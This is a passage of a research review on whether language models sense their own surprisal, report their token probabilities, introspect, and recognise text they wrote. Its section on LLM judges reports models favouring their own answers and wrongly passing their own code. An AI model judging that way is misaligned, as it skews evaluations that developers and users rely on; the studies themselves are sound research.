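Something similar applies to the results on training stages. OLMo-3 32B is useful here because its developers released versions from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two replies, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that software can check. G. and Lindsey tested each version on its own replies and on those of the same five models:

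- The base version showed essentially no gap.
- After SFT, entropy was lower on the model's own text in the assistant's turn, but higher in the user's turn and without the chat format.
- After DPO, it was lower in all three formats.
- After RLVR, the gap widened, mainly outside the assistant's turn.

SFT and DPO train on text that the model didn't sample itself, so a model doesn't have to train on its own output to develop the gap. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on assistant replies makes the model more confident in that role, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, and this lack of surprise makes it more confident still.

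However, OLMo's own replies changed at every stage while the comparison texts stayed the same. If post-training made the replies more formulaic, they would have become easier for any model to predict. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that post-training narrows what models write. They measured the branching factor, the exponential of average entropy, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. On a story-writing task, SFT reduced it by 42% in OLMo-2 7B and DPO by another 21%. In the 13B version, the figures were 15% and 26%. To separate the two effects in OLMo-3, one could measure another model's entropy on the replies from each stage. If it fell by as much as OLMo-3's did, more predictable replies would explain the drop.

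### Recognition or familiarity

The five-model comparison rules out the explanation that the text is equally predictable to every model, but not that it is especially familiar to one. The phrases Llama uses most and the ways it organises answers are presumably common in the data that shaped its replies. Llama would then be more confident when reading them, whoever wrote them. G. and Lindsey call the lower entropy implicit recognition. That term is fair if it means only that the model responds differently to its own text, but the results can be explained without the model judging who wrote it.

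Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with another model's words. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B answer questions, but whenever its top choice had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the next word. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor fell sharply afterwards. A few typical assistant phrases seem to have been enough to make the rest more predictable. A word can therefore lower entropy through what it implies about the rest of the text, even when the model gave that word a low probability.

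A model's persona also affects its entropy. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to answer as a pirate or as a scientist, each still had the lowest entropy on its own replies. They then had Llama alone write and read as eight different characters. Entropy was lower when the same character wrote and read the text, and lowest when that character was the default assistant. Entropy therefore depends on how well the text fits what the model would write in its current role. A mark that Llama leaves on everything it writes can't explain these differences, because Llama wrote all of the text.

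A mismatch in role also becomes less surprising as the text continues. G. had Llama answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then measured its surprisal on the same answers with an ordinary assistant prompt. Average surprisal over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high as with the original prompt, but the difference shrank over the next several dozen tokens. Surprise would therefore be most useful as an authorship cue near the start of inserted text, before the model adapts to the style.

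However, the surprisal figures for the first token look wrong. They range from 15 to 22 nats even with the original prompt, whereas giving every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would give only 11.8. A model would almost never sample such an unlikely token, so the researcher may have formatted the text differently when measuring its surprisal than when generating it. Since the averages include the first token, this could have distorted the early part of the comparison.

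Low entropy is not enough for a model to accept text as its own. G. found that Llama had very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet denied writing them. G. and Lindsey found that an opening on an unplanned topic raised entropy, but Llama's explicit reports of such openings seemed to depend on information other than entropy.

The link between surprise and the own-text gap is still a hypothesis. Surprise steering changes entropy, and large post-trained models have lower entropy on their own text, but G. and Lindsey don't show that differences in surprise cause this lower entropy. A direct test would hold the surprise component of the hidden states at the same value while Llama read its own replies and another model's. If surprise explains the gap, most of the gap should disappear.

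### Evidence from other models

The intervention evidence is narrow. The token-substitution test and both steering experiments used Llama-3.1-70B, and the 20 chat prompts were mostly requests for textbook explanations. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the surprise steering. Several studies have examined how entropy changes after unexpected text, which is an easier question.

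Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. In three pairs of base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped after the random text and then generally fell again as the model wrote more. This agrees with the finding that a base model's entropy responds to surprise. But random tokens are also meaningless, so they would make the next token hard for any model to predict.

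They also tried meaningful surprises. In one scenario, a model was planning a warehouse robot's route and received a message that a cart had blocked the corridor. In the control version, the robot had reached the corridor as planned. The unexpected message usually raised the branching factor, although the effect was small in the most heavily post-trained models. The blocked corridor also gives the model a harder problem, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of surprise either.

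*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested a wider range of models, 19 from eight families. Whenever a model wrote "the" in an answer, the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" before the model continued. Over the next eight tokens, average entropy was 0.16 to 0.92 nats higher than in the model's unaltered answer. Entropy rose even in the smallest models, which have around 2B parameters, a size at which G. and Lindsey found little or no own-text gap. A model can evidently react to an odd word without being more confident on its own writing in general.

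Cetoli also reports that surprisal rose by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. The measurement excluded the inserted word, and the models always chose their most likely token, so the rise means only that their top choices for the following tokens had become less probable. It isn't separate evidence that the models registered the inserted word.

The baseline probably exaggerates both increases. Cetoli compared the tokens after each replacement with the average for the whole unaltered answer. The word after "the" is often a noun, which tends to be harder to predict than the average word, so entropy might have been higher at those points even without a replacement. Cetoli acknowledges that it would be more thorough to compare the eight tokens after each replacement with the eight that would have followed the original word.

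AI agents mix their own text with large amounts of text from other sources, such as error messages and search results. G. and Lindsey didn't test this setting. *ProCredit* (2026) found that entropy over the first 120 tokens agents wrote after a tool result was higher after errors than after ordinary results from the same run. How large the difference was and how long it lasted depended on the model's size and training. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), the pattern also depended on the software that connected the model to its tools. With one program, Gemma-4-31B's average entropy was highest in runs with a single tool call. With another, among runs that ended in a wrong answer, it was highest in those with around four calls. A change in an agent's entropy is therefore hard to interpret as a reaction to someone else's text, because task difficulty and software design can also change it.

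## Asking models to report their own probabilities

G. and Lindsey's steering results suggest that Llama uses something like a measure of surprise, but a model could use such a measure without being able to report it. The simplest way to test whether models can report it is to ask them. Models are fairly good at answering questions about which words are likely, but the best-controlled study found no sign that they use their own probabilities to answer. Training can teach a model to predict features of its own short answers better than another model can, although it may do this without reading any probability.

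### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Research on "confidence" and "introspection" covers at least three different questions:

| Question to the model | What the correct answer depends on |
|---|---|
| What probability did you give "coffee" after "She drank a cup of"? | The model's next-token probabilities |
| How likely is it that your answer, "Paris", is right? | How often the model gets such questions right |
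| If someone asked you to name an animal, what would its second letter be? | What the model would write |

Only the question about "coffee" asks for something that converts directly into surprisal.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that post-training makes models overconfident even about which token comes next. A model that could read its own token probabilities perfectly might therefore still misjudge how likely its answers are to be correct.

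Most research has been about confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) distinguished a percentage the model writes from two measures based on its logits: the probability of the answer itself, and the probability of "True" as the next word after the answer. Ni et al. (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found that models expressed more confidence in words than their token probabilities implied, and that this stated confidence was a worse guide than the probabilities to whether they were right. Ni et al. suggest that models may have no access to the probability distribution of an answer when they describe their confidence. But models might also have learned to sound sure from their training text.

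Wagner and Abend think models should explicitly state the probabilities of events. If they are right, a stated probability that differs from the token probability is a mistake only when the question was about the token.

### Comparing a judgement with a difference in surprisal

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, avoided asking for numbers. They gave models pairs of sentences, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", and compared two measures of which one the model preferred. The direct measure comes from the probabilities the model assigns when it reads each sentence:

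$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The log-probability of a sentence is the negative of the total surprisal of its tokens. If two sentences had log-probabilities of −22 and −26, ΔDirect would be 4, meaning that the second had 4 nats more surprisal than the first.

For the other measure, ΔMeta, the researchers asked a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and looked at the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They asked it twice with the sentences in opposite orders, because models may favour one position. With invented numbers:

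| Order | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Log ratio in favour of "themselves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "themselves" first | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| "itself" first | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

ΔMeta is the average of the last column, 1.30. It has the same sign as ΔDirect, so the grammatical sentence scores higher on both measures. The two numbers needn't be equal, but if the model's answers reflect its probabilities, pairs with a large ΔDirect should also tend to have a large ΔMeta.

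Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a model's answers are based on its own probabilities. Llama's answers and probabilities both depend on what it learned about English, so they could agree without one causing the other. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. A better match would be evidence of privileged access, meaning that the model has access to information about itself that an outsider doesn't. Their closest comparisons were between versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in their random starting weights.

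### Twenty-one models and no advantage

Song and colleagues tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5, OLMo-2 and Mistral families. None had extra training for the task. The grammar experiment used 1,048 sentence pairs and eight wordings of the question. The main analysis used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, because easy pairs don't show differences between models.

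All the models did better than chance by both measures, so they understood the questions at least partly. Models with 70 billion parameters or more were more accurate when asked than when the researchers compared probabilities, and the reverse was true of smaller models. But the two measures agreed only weakly. The correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

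Models also had no clear advantage in reporting their own probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of versions with different starting weights, its base or instruct counterpart, and other models in the same family. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, and only by 0.03.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. They used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The nonsense and random sequences had no right answer, so the models couldn't agree just because they all knew it. Again, there was no extra match between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

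The statistical test could miss a model that does report its own probabilities, because it looks for a boost when a model is paired with itself, beyond what the similarity between models predicts. Suppose a model's answers were its own ΔDirect plus random noise, and had a correlation of 0.25 with that ΔDirect. If another model's ΔDirect had a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's, the first model's answers would have a correlation of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 with the other model's ΔDirect. Similarity would fully explain the drop from 0.25 to 0.20, so the test would find no boost. The actual results count against such noisy self-reports, however, because after adjusting for similarity, answers matched unrelated models' probabilities slightly better than the model's own.

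The wording of the questions limits the result more. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, so even a model that could read its own surprisal might not use it to answer. The study suggests that models don't use their own probabilities for such questions, but it doesn't show whether they could if asked about them directly. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger commercial models might succeed.

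### Training models to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour. They recorded a model's reply to a prompt, then asked the model in a separate conversation to predict a feature of that reply, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

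One test for privileged access compared a model's predictions of its own replies with those of a second model trained on the same facts about the first. Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's replies, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so the advantage didn't come from one model being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

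In another experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Memorised facts about its earlier answers can't easily explain this.

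The calibration results come closest to models reporting their own probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it is well calibrated, it will say "a" 70% of the time when asked for the second letter of its answer. Llama's average error on this kind of test fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after training on its own replies. A different model trained to predict Llama's replies had an average error of 21.3 points. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they didn't reveal how likely the alternatives were.

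But the researchers sampled the model's one-letter predictions 20 times for each prompt and counted them, so the model never had to state a probability. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its reply internally and then work out the requested feature. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might first arrive at "Fuji" and then at the second letter, "u". If it simulated "cat", "bear" and "bat" in the usual proportions, its predictions would have the right frequencies even if it had no way to report them. Simulating an upcoming answer also doesn't require any record of how surprising an earlier token was.

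The ability was limited. Models couldn't predict features of longer replies, such as whether a film review would be positive. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

Song and colleagues object that the two models in each comparison were quite different. GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly because it learned from different data, even if Llama has no special access to itself. Testing the models in both directions doesn't remove this problem, since each could be bad at predicting the other. Training two near-identical models to predict each other would be a better test.

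### Self-prediction without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) looked for the same advantage in models not trained in self-prediction. In the task closest to token prediction, a model had to name the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in its upcoming reply, without reasoning first. Other tasks included predicting its choice in an ethical dilemma and identifying which of several similar questions had produced a reply.

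On average across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is some evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on fine-tuning. The advantage is probably modest for individual words, since the average self-prediction score there was 54.6%, well within the range of 38.2% to 60.4% that the paper lists for individual models. The comparison didn't include near-identical models, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

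In the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, which action it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. However, asking the model what it would decide after careful thought might simply prompt a more careful answer. Naphade and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They found that the self-prediction prompt spread Qwen3-32B's attention more widely over the text, and they suggest that this led to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

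They also trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although this training never included that question. It may have learned to associate each question with a word, then retrieved that word both when answering and when predicting its answer. That would be a form of self-knowledge, but it would rely on learned associations and wouldn't require the model to measure its current state.

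### Is inferring the temperature introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a less demanding standard, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. Their example was sampling temperature, which the network doesn't receive as an input. They asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low", and at a high setting it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "high".

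The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the answer, so these reports meet the standard. Comșa and Shanahan note that the model was sometimes wrong and that they weren't trying to measure its accuracy. They also think a model could do the same in reasoning that the user never sees.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this standard too weak. In their analogy, someone shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly say whether they have a fever, but only by reading what anyone else could read. They argue that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

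One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. It asked them to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and to judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

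This is evidence about whether models can use their surprisal, because surprisal would have helped. If the choices in a sentence were like the tea example, the model's excess surprisal would average about −0.40 nats per token at a temperature of 0.5 and +0.30 at 1.5. Over a dozen such choices, the total would usually distinguish the two settings. The models may have lacked this information or not known that it was relevant. Surprisal would also be less useful for a plain factual sentence with few open choices.

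The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection", since both groups accept that the model judges its temperature from the text. Lindsey's rule that a report mustn't depend on text the model can reread would also exclude these cases. The stricter standard is more useful here because a model that can judge its text only as well as any other reader could isn't using its own surprisal.

### Asking for the distribution itself

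Few researchers have asked a model directly about its token probabilities. Laine and colleagues' 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset includes a task called Predict Tokens. Binder and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 0.26 on it, and 0.41 after training to predict itself. Training on similar tasks that didn't require self-prediction left the score at 0.26. So the self-prediction training carried over to this task, but better token prediction is little evidence that GPT-4o could state the tokens' probabilities.

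Other studies compare stated confidence with token probability, but their questions are about correctness. A model could rightly be confident in a word that was improbable because it had a good synonym. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) had models choose labels such as "very certain" for their answers. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compares models' stated confidence in parts of a translation with the probability and entropy at each token.

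Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked a model to describe the whole range of answers it might give, not just report a single number. For example, it might say that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse and Marseille are possible. To score a description, they sampled 50 answers from the model and hid words in further answers. A second model then guessed the hidden words, once with the description and once with the 50 samples. If the description captured the distribution well, the two sets of guesses should be about the same.

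Even advanced reasoning models did poorly when asked directly to describe the distribution of their own answers. They did much better when they could first see a sample of those answers and summarise it. An outsider could summarise the same sample, so this success isn't evidence of privileged access. It suggests that the models have trouble accessing the distribution rather than describing it.

None of these experiments involves showing a model a passage, asking what probability it gave to a particular token, and comparing the answer with the actual probability. Such a test would be easy to run on an open model. It should include tokens to which near-identical models give higher or lower probabilities than the tested model does, because the model could estimate most other tokens' probabilities roughly correctly from general knowledge of English.

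### Information that a probe can read and the model can't report

The earlier probing results show that hidden states contain some information about past surprisal, but a model may still be unable to report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured this kind of gap with artificial disturbances instead of surprisal. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the hidden states of every word in one of them. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered, and trained a linear probe to identify it from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

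| Version of the model | Layer of the disturbance | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The early gap is the largest, but a model with so little training may not have been able to interpret the question. The probe was also trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model was given none. The layer 6 result is more informative, because the released model could clearly answer the question when the disturbance was at layer 0. Information about the altered sentence still reached the last token, but the model often failed to use it to answer correctly.

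A probe's success can also be weak evidence of what a model has learned. Even in an untrained OLMo, a probe located the disturbance 37.2% of the time, because attention with random weights carried some trace of it to the end of the prompt. The disturbances were four times the length of a typical hidden state, and an unexpected word in ordinary text would presumably leave a subtler trace.

Whether a model can report surprisal may also depend on which layer computes it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) fine-tuned models to make decisions according to hidden preferences and found that some became able to report those preferences without being trained to. The preferences moved to earlier layers as this ability emerged, which fits the idea that a model can report information only if it is available before the layers that put it into words. This may make surprisal unusually hard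 to report, because a transformer has no good prediction to compare a token with until fairly late in the network.

### Detecting that something is odd

A model might also correctly report an internal disturbance without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines experiments in which researchers add a vector for some concept to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it notices. Every altered trial is also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd, without being able to tell that the oddness came from its own activations.

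To separate the two, the researchers added trials in which only the prompt made the model behave oddly, by telling it that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B rarely reported a disturbance on normal trials and often detected real ones, but they also frequently labelled the prompted trials as internal disturbances. When given a separate option for changes to the prompt, neither model could reliably tell these changes from internal disturbances.

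Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model not only to have privileged access but also to represent something about its own representations. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is unusually long. The rule could be very accurate, and an outsider who saw only the text couldn't match it, but it wouldn't involve any representation of the model's own processing. They make a similar point about Binder and colleagues' results, since a model that simulates its own reply has privileged access to it but needn't represent anything about how it produced the reply.

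This demand may be stricter than necessary for surprisal. A signal that a token was unlikely can flag anomalies, and a model could use it to judge authorship without representing itself in any other way. The signal does need to depend on the model's own predictions, though, rather than on features that any reader would find odd. Confusion between prompted and internal causes is a more practical problem. A model that detects an odd word in its own turn still has to determine whether someone inserted it, earlier instructions made it likely, or the model happened to sample an unlikely word.

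*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) supports part of the objection, arguing that models can detect a disturbance without being able to identify the concept involved. No one appears to have replied directly to Singh and colleagues as of December 2026, but *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* offers some of the internal evidence they ask for, in the case of learned preferences. In models that reported their preferences accurately, the components that mattered for making a decision overlapped more with those that mattered for describing it. The same comparison for surprisal would check whether the components that raise entropy after an unexpected token also influence the model's answer when someone asks how likely that token was.

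## Whether models claim the texts they find predictable

A model that can't report how probable a token was might still use that information to judge who wrote a text. The simplest test is to show a model a text in a user's message, ask whether it wrote the text, and compare its answer with how predictable the text is to it. In Llama-3-8B, the two are almost unrelated. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, they are closely related when the texts come from different personas, but the model also denies writing famous passages that it can predict almost perfectly.

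### Recognition, preference and perplexity

Developers often use language models to grade answers, and these models tend to favour their own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to pick out its own summary when paired with one by another model or a person. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time.

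Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, in a roughly linear relationship. To rule out other explanations, Panickssery and colleagues trained more versions on unrelated tasks, such as judging the summaries' length or number of vowels. The scores of these versions fell on the same line. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis, but it also suggests that something other than recognition can change both scores together. In a more direct test, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

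Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require recognition. Models may simply favour text they find predictable, which their own text usually is. They measured predictability by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t\right)$$

An average surprisal of 0.87 nats, as in the tea example, gives a perplexity of about 2.4.

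Wataoka and colleagues had eight models judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, where people had already chosen the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight models. For six of the models, the researchers could calculate perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. Most of the six favoured low-perplexity replies, four of them more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply itself.

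This evidence is incomplete because perplexities were not available for GPT-4, which had the largest bias. One of the six models, oasst-pythia-12b, also slightly underrated its own replies, even though they had lower perplexity and it favoured low-perplexity replies more than people did. Favouring predictable text therefore doesn't always lead a model to favour its own replies.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared the two explanations in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had models judge whether outputs met specific requirements, and counted how often a judge said an output met a requirement when it didn't. The table gives this error rate for a judge's own outputs divided by the rate for unrelated models' outputs, so 1 means no bias. The figures combine nine open models.

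| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter of outputs | Own outputs the judge recognised | Own outputs it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

On the programming tasks, judges favoured their own work even among the quarter of outputs they found most predictable, so low perplexity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the other two benchmarks, little or no bias remained in that quarter. Recognition made a large difference on the programming tasks, but a judge might both claim a program as its own and wrongly pass it because it looks good.

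Other studies suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference for an answer and the answer's perplexity. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges rated selections that carried no trace of any model's writing style. Each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, but self-preference was not significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. Labels had a clearer effect, with judges giving their own work an average score of 5.16 when the label correctly named them as the author and 4.60 when it named another author.

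In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. The model then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average when judging answers to a different set of questions. The training only taught the model how to answer questions about authorship, so it probably didn't make Qwen's text much more predictable to the model. A model's preference for a text can therefore depend on whether it claims to have written it.

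There may also be less self-preference to explain than early studies suggested. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that, across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded a control baseline that accounts for judges' ordinary mistakes. Wataoka and colleagues also asked only which reply was better, not who had written it, so perplexity could influence judgements of quality without influencing judgements of authorship.

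### Authorship claims in Llama-3-8B

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) directly compared perplexity with authorship claims. They used three collections of summaries and one of continued texts. The model saw its own version and someone else's, and had to choose the one it had written. At first it did surprisingly well, partly because its texts were often longer. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its writing from people's, but had little or no ability to tell it from other chat models'.

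The table compares the model's texts with human ones, and perplexity would have been a good cue for telling them apart. The last column gives the correlation between the ratio of the two texts' perplexities and the ratio of the probabilities the model gave to having written them. This correlation would be negative if the model tended to claim the more predictable text.

| Texts | Median perplexity, own ÷ human | Pairs where own text had lower perplexity | Correlation with claims |
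|---|---|---|---|
| CNN summaries | 0.53 | 80% | 0.04 |
| XSUM summaries | 0.91 | 54% | −0.01 |
| Dolly summaries | 0.74 | 64% | 0.06 |
| Continued texts | 0.11 | 99% | −0.04 |

For the continued texts, a model that always chose the more predictable version would have been right 99% of the time. In the comparisons with people and other models, none of the 18 correlations was above 0.16, and 16 had the wrong sign. In most cases the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

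This is strong evidence that Llama-3-8B doesn't simply claim the text with the lower perplexity. It is weaker evidence about larger models, because the gap in entropy between a model's own text and other text seems to grow with model size. Perplexity also averages over a whole text, so the test could miss a judgement that depends on a few very surprising tokens.

Ackerman and Panickssery think the model learned during post-training what its own writing is like. They showed it one text at a time and compared the probability it gave to "Yes, I wrote this" for its own texts and for human ones. In three of the four collections, the probability was higher for its own text 57% to 66% of the time. The base version was at chance in all four.

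### A vector that controls the claims

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to authorship. They selected 290 pairs of texts in which the model had correctly identified its own text as its own and the human text as not its own, and averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two texts. To avoid finding a direction that merely favours certain answers, they removed the parts associated with words such as "Yes", "A" and "I".

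Adding the resulting vector around layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32 could make the model claim it wrote every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. Removing the vector at layer 16 cut the rate of claims from about 50% to under 30%, without affecting answers to unrelated questions. The researchers also added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, which they call "coloring". This could change which of two texts the model said it had written, so the vector does more than push the model towards saying "me".

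The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. The text's own tokens activated it most in layers 4 to 6, even in the base model and without any question about authorship. These layers are too early for the model to have done much to compare the text with its earlier predictions. The vector therefore seems to measure whether text sounds like a chat assistant more than it measures surprise.

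The vector's natural activation also explains little of the variation in which texts the model claims. Among the model's own texts, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.15. The researchers built the vector from correct judgements, so it may combine the features that lead to a judgement with the judgement itself.

### Self-recognition in newer models

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no self-recognition in ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model read 1,000 short texts, a tenth of which it had written, and said whether each was its own. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged only 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about chance. On the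 longer texts, they chose a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, though those models had written only 40% of the texts.

These results partly reflect how willing the models were to claim text. GPT-5, for example, reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. A model this cautious could find its own text more familiar and still answer "no" every time. Ackerman and Panickssery avoided this problem by comparing the probability of a "yes" answer across texts.

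St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models and found that how well they recognized their own text depended heavily on the type of text and the way the question was asked. Models did better when comparing two texts than when judging one, and they tended to claim the better text as their own. Differences in the models' ratings on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in each model's accuracy. Lindsey reports that Davidson and colleagues found in 2024 that models chose the answer they thought was best. But when St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against an equally rated model, most models were still above chance.

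The latest models can recognise the style of particular developers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the AI that wrote a text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for about 98% or more of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They rarely identified the exact model. Opus 5.5 correctly identified none of the 24 models released in 2026, and Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for one text out of 1,792.

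Claude might infer from its own surprisal that it didn't write a text, but not whether GPT or Gemini did. These models must therefore have learned something about how other models write. The clues they cited included spaced dashes and dry wit for Claude, and stock clichés for Gemini. They also attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output. A model also finds its own usual style predictable, so its claims could correlate with predictability even if it judged by style alone.

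*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also suggests that a model's text can be identified from information other than surprise. The researchers trained linear classifiers on hidden states to tell a model's news summaries from human ones. The classifiers worked about equally well at every layer after the first. If they relied on comparing the text with the model's prediction, they should have improved in later layers as the prediction formed.

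### Claims across personas

G. found a much stronger relationship between predictability and claims of authorship in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a professor, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged the summaries as each of those characters and as the default Assistant. G. measured the probability the model gave to the answer "Me".

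The character that had written a summary was always the most likely to claim it, with an average probability of 0.78. In a smaller test with ten characters, the Assistant's average ranged from 0.89 for the librarian's summaries to 0.05 for the pirate's. G. compared the Assistant's claims with an entropy gap for each character $p$:

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

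The paper describes $H$ as how surprised the model is, but $H$ is the average entropy. The harder the Assistant found a character's text to predict, compared with how hard the character itself found it, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the text. The correlation between this gap and the claims was −0.81.

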